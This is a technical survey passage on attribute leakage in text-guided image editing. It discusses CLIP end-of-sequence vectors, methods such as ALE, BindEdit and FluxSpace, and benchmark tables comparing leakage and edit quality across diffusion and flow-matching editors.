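Cross-attention passes this mixing on to the image. Suppose that a location where the apple should appear puts 70% of its attention weight on "golden" and "apple" and 30% on the EOS vectors. If the word values described only the apple and the EOS values were half diamond and half apple, 15% of what the location receives would describe the diamond. A mask can stop the word "diamond" from acting on the apple's region, but it cannot separate the two objects within an EOS vector.

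In *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024) tried this caption with end-token substitution, a partial remedy that takes the EOS vectors from a prompt without the adjectives, here "a diamond and an apple". They also encoded the two phrases separately and masked the attention. The apple still had a diamond-like decoration, presumably because the substituted EOS vectors still encoded both nouns.

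### Removing the leakage

Mun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage:

- **Target-external leakage** affects parts of the picture that the request does not mention. In the pepper example, a green pepper that should have stayed as it was turned golden.
- **Target-internal leakage** passes from one edited object to another, as when the golden apple looks like a pumpkin.

Simply deleting the content of the EOS vectors does not work. When Mun and colleagues replaced them with zeros or with the EOS vectors of an empty prompt, the pictures often failed to show the requested objects. Their own method, Attribute-Leakage-free Editing (ALE), keeps the content but separates it by object:

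1. Encode each phrase alone, such as "a red diamond" and "a golden apple", so that each has its own EOS vectors.
2. Find the region of each object in the photograph with a segmentation model. In each region, use only the values from that object's phrase.
3. After each denoising step, copy the background from the original photograph's version of that step.

The second step replaces the usual output of cross-attention with

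A = Σ (M ⊙ mᵢ) Vᵢ + (M ⊙ m_back) V_base

where M contains the attention weights, mᵢ is the mask for object i, Vᵢ contains the values from its phrase, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The last term covers the background. The weights M still come from the whole prompt, so words can still affect each other's influence at a location. But the content that reaches the apple's region now comes only from "a golden apple".

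To test the method, Mun and colleagues built ALE-Bench, which has 3,000 edits of 20 pictures. The edits change the colour, material or type of one to three objects. Both leakage scores are CLIP similarities multiplied by 100. The target-external score compares the background with the captions of the edited objects, and the target-internal score compares each edited region with the captions of the other objects. Lower scores are better. InfEdit leaked least of the earlier methods. The middle three rows of the table use ALE's masks and background copying with different EOS vectors.

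| Method | Target-external leakage | Target-internal leakage | Match with request (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfEdit | 19.59 | 16.69 | 21.78 |
| ALE with the whole prompt's EOS vectors | 16.02 | 15.81 | 21.86 |
| ALE with EOS vectors set to zero | 15.74 | 15.23 | 20.78 |
| ALE with EOS vectors of an empty prompt | 15.86 | 15.33 | 21.25 |
| full ALE | 16.03 | 15.28 | 22.20 |

ALE leaks less than InfEdit, and its edits match the request slightly better. Zeroing the EOS vectors gives the lowest leakage but also the weakest edits, and a weaker edit has less effect that could leak.

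The table does not support Mun and colleagues' description of the EOS vectors as the root cause of leakage. Changing these vectors made no difference to target-external leakage once the method copied the background from the photograph. Without the copying, which hides background leakage but doesn't prevent it, the score was 18.99, not much better than InfEdit's.

Target-internal leakage is a better test of the embeddings. A version with background copying but without region-specific values scored 16.58. Adding these values while keeping the whole prompt's EOS vectors lowered the score to 15.81, and giving each object its own EOS vectors lowered it to 15.28. If the variants are otherwise identical, the EOS vectors account for about 0.5 of the 1.3-point improvement and the control of attention for the rest, so the EOS vectors are a cause but probably not the main one.

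ALE also depends on the segmentation model, and it failed when that model could not find the object. It does not support changing pose or style, or adding and deleting objects. On PIE-Bench, which mostly tests single edits, it again leaked least, but its edits matched the request slightly less well (22.87) than those of three of the four earlier methods.

### Using the EOS vector to make an edit

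The vector that spreads attributes between objects can also make fairly clean edits. Yesiltepe, Dalva and Yanardag (2024), in *The Curious Case of End Token*, keep the word vectors of a prompt and replace its EOS vector with that of another:

σ(s, g) = [s_words | w · g_EOS]

Here s is the embedding of a prompt such as "a headshot of a woman", g is the embedding of a prompt such as "a woman with eyeglasses", and w sets the strength. With the same starting noise, Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws a similar woman wearing glasses. The method, which needs no training, also put cars in front of the sea and turned pictures of a dog into paintings.

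This fits the explanation of leakage. The word vectors seem to preserve the original subject, while the EOS vector adds an attribute without specifying where it belongs. In a portrait of one person, there is only one sensible place for glasses. With two people, the same swap would probably put glasses on both, but the published tests of faces show one person at a time.

In a study with 25 participants, the method scored 3.20 out of 5 for edit quality and 3.12 for disentanglement. It did better than two of the three earlier methods but worse than LEDITS++, which scored 3.58 and 3.27. The disentanglement score is poor evidence that the method leaves other features unchanged, because participants rated only whether the requested feature, such as makeup, was visible. Only the edit quality question mentioned preserving the person's identity.

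Yesiltepe and colleagues also report side effects that they attribute to biases in CLIP. For example, changing a man's eyes to blue could remove his beard, which also happened with the earlier methods. The EOS vector comes from a whole caption, so it may include whatever CLIP associates with blue eyes.

### Changing one subject's vector

An alternative is to leave the EOS vector alone and edit the vector of a single noun. Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, first do this by simple subtraction. They embed "an old person" and "a young person", take the difference between the two vectors for "person", and average it over many such pairs. They then add a multiple of the result to one noun in a new prompt:

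e′(woman) = e(woman) + α · Δe

In "a photo of a woman standing next to a man", adding Δe to the vector for "woman" after the encoder has finished should in principle age only the woman, because it leaves all the other vectors unchanged. Writing "an old woman" instead would let "old" affect every later vector, including those for "man" and EOS.

The subtraction works because the noun's vector contains information from the adjectives before it. For the same reason, it cannot produce a direction for a description that follows the noun, such as "person wearing a colorful outfit". The directions can also have side effects. For example, one for the price of a vehicle sometimes made the car face the other way.

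The second method uses the image generator to find a better direction:

1. Generate a picture of "a photo of a person" and add noise to it.
2. Let the generator predict the clean picture from three prompts: the original one, one with "old" and one with "young".
3. Compute a target prediction, x_target = x_original + α · (x_old − x_young), for a random α.
4. Adjust Δe until adding α · Δe to the vector for "person" produces this target.

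On SDXL, Baumann and colleagues found that the learned directions caused fewer unwanted changes than the subtracted ones. Both methods used the same encoder and generator, so much of the entanglement came from how the direction was found. However, the advantage was clear only for steps in the negative direction, such as towards "young". They also measured edit strength with CLIP, which is not an independent measure.

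The learned directions still had some side effects. Aging a woman sitting on a sofa in her flat also changed the sofa and the plants. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to associations in the generator. The learned direction could also contain these associations, because its training target includes every difference between the pictures for "old" and "young". Skipping the edit during the first few denoising steps, when the layout forms, considerably reduced these changes.

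Directions that Baumann and colleagues learned on SDXL also worked in other generators that share one of its two CLIP encoders, including one that is not a diffusion model. This is good evidence that the directions belong to CLIP's token embeddings rather than to one generator. Baumann and colleagues note that even with separate directions, the generators still sometimes mix up attributes between subjects.

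### Leakage inside the generator

*BindEdit* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the generator's attention. In one example, a request to turn two birds into a teddy bear and a cat produced a single animal with features of both, because cross-attention had spread the words for each target over both birds. Self-attention, which exchanges information between locations in the picture without using any text embedding, can then blend the two objects further.

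They describe another type of leakage that occurs only in editing. In a picture of four paintings of dogs, the request was to replace three of the dogs with two birds and a rabbit. The prompt still contained "a dog" for the fourth painting, and the generator also applied this phrase to the other three, so the new animals kept dog-like features.

BindEdit corrects the unfinished picture during denoising. For each object, it computes the share S of attention that stays within the permitted region, once for cross-attention and once for self-attention. It then lowers the loss

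L = average over objects of (1 − S_cross · S_self)

Because the shares are multiplied, a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. If S_cross is 0.9 but S_self is 0.2, the loss is 0.82. A separate loss weakens "a dog" inside the regions that should change.

Like ALE, BindEdit needs a mask for each object. Park and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods of its type. Tighter control of attention can compensate for entangled text embeddings, so an improvement from it does not show that the embeddings were free of entanglement.

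### Which editors still use CLIP

The experiments with EOS and noun vectors apply directly only to generators that take CLIP's token embeddings as input, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1 and SDXL. They could also apply to Stable Diffusion 3, though its T5 encoder may compensate for CLIP's weaknesses. For FLUX.1, only results on CLIP's pooled embedding are relevant. No CLIP findings apply directly to FLUX.2 Klein or to Qwen-Image, which uses a vision-language model as its text encoder. According to Zang and colleagues, developers adopted language-model-style editors because they understand instructions better.

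Commercial image editors change quickly. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026) lists GPT Image 2.6, Nano Banana 2.1, Seedream 5.0 Pro and FLUX 3 among those available in November 2026. Users cannot tell from the pictures whether these editors take CLIP's embeddings as input.

### Edit directions in FLUX.1

FLUX.1 uses joint attention, in which T5's token embeddings and the image tokens exchange information. The text vectors therefore change as the picture develops, unlike in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

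Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2025), in *FluxSpace*, edit the outputs of the attention layers. To add glasses, the method computes the output of each layer with the original prompt (l), with the prompt "eyeglasses" (l_e) and with an empty prompt (l_∅). The edited output is

l̂ = l + λ · (l_e − proj(l_e))

where proj(l_e) is the part of l_e that points along l_∅. The subtraction removes what the layer would produce without any text and leaves the contribution of "eyeglasses". A mask then limits the edit to locations that respond strongly to the new prompt. The method needs no training, and it recomputes the direction for each picture and each step, so it does not rely on a single "glasses" vector for all faces.

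For changes of overall appearance, such as a comic style, the method edits CLIP's pooled embedding. It removes from the new caption's embedding c_e the part that points along the original embedding c, and mixes the rest, c_e′, with the original:

ĉ = (1 − λ) · c + λ · c_e′

With all other edits switched off, raising λ gradually turned a portrait photograph into a comic. This confirms that the pooled embedding can control style in FLUX.1.

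However, the projection does not isolate the style. Suppose that c = m + a and c_e = m + b, where m is the mean of all caption embeddings, a and b are the parts specific to each caption, and m, a and b have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. Removing the part of c_e along c leaves ½m − ½a + b, and the −½a term moves the embedding away from the original caption. At λ = 0.5, which most of the experiments use, the result is ¾m + ¼a + ½b, so the original description has half the weight of the new one. If FLUX.1's pooled embeddings have a large shared mean, like the caption embeddings that Levi and Gilboa measured, centring them first would avoid this movement away from the original.

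Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag compared their method with four others on 60 images, adding glasses or a smile. CLIP similarity measures how well each edit matches the request, and DINO similarity to the original picture measures preservation. Fifty people also rated the edits from 1 to 5. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Glasses: match | Glasses: preservation | Smile: match | Smile: preservation | Rating |
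|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDITS++ | 0.372 | 0.918 | 0.363 | 0.911 | 3.04 |
| TurboEdit | 0.363 | 0.895 | 0.369 | 0.908 | 2.75 |
| Sliders-FLUX | 0.288 | 0.786 | 0.362 | 0.868 | 3.34 |
| RF-Inversion | 0.305 | 0.936 | 0.344 | 0.913 | 2.91 |
| FluxSpace | 0.318 | 0.940 | 0.350 | 0.935 | 4.19 |

FluxSpace preserved the original best and received by far the highest rating. It matched the request less closely than LEDITS++ and TurboEdit did, although Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag point out that TurboEdit changed people's identities. The comparison does not show that replacing CLIP's token embeddings with T5's makes edits cleaner, because LEDITS++ and TurboEdit used versions of SDXL, which differs from FLUX.1 in much more than its text encoder. The measurements also cover only two facial attributes and do not test for leakage between objects.

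### Leakage with other text encoders

Leakage between objects also occurs in editors that do not use CLIP's token embeddings. In *Shifting the Breaking Point of Flow Matching for Multi-Instance Editing*, Zaccagnino, Quattrini and colleagues (2026) attribute leakage in FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model developed from FLUX.1, to both the text encoder, which mixes the instructions when a user joins them into one prompt, and joint attention, which lets every instruction act on every region. T5 does not have CLIP's one-way restriction, so each of its vectors can draw on the whole prompt, and a later object can affect an earlier one even without an EOS vector.

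Their remedy resembles ALE's. They encode each instruction separately and mask the attention scores so that an instruction has zero weight on another object's region. In the middle layers, the mask also blocks attention between edited regions, but in the early and late layers these regions can exchange information, which keeps the picture coherent. Zaccagnino and colleagues tested the method on photographs and on infographics, where the model had to replace many blocks of text with translations. They report that edits interfered less with each other and stayed closer to their regions. Because the method changes both the encoding and the attention, we can't tell from this result how much of the leakage came from T5.

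Encoding the instructions separately may not be enough in such models. The *Padding Tone* experiments included FLUX schnell, whose padding vectors contain almost no information about the prompt when they leave T5. The generator adds information to them during denoising. When the researchers kept only the padding vectors and replaced the prompt's vectors with those of an empty prompt before every attention block, the pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the originals, against 0.46 when all the vectors came from the empty prompt. A generator that changes its text vectors could therefore mix two objects even if they were encoded separately.

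Recent models also make such errors. *TexTailor* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image failed on the prompt "a blue cloud and a white sky" and that Stable Diffusion 3.5 sometimes confused colours and objects. The cloud prompt reverses the usual colours, so Qwen-Image may have followed what is common in its training pictures. Replacing CLIP evidently does not eliminate these errors, but a few examples are not enough to tell whether it makes them rarer.

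Off-target changes are also common when the object to be edited is small. In *DLEBench* (2026), GPT-Image-1 tended to change other parts of the picture when it failed to find the target, and Step1X-Edit and Gemini-3-Pro often changed too much, though Gemini-3-Pro still had the highest average score, 65.55. These are failures to find the right object and limit the edit to it, so they are weak evidence about any text encoder.

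A direct test would run the same generator with different encoders on a benchmark such as ALE-Bench. Stable Diffusion 3 is a good candidate because its developers trained it to work without some of its text encoders. If leakage between objects were as high with T5 alone as with CLIP alone, the generator would be the more likely cause.
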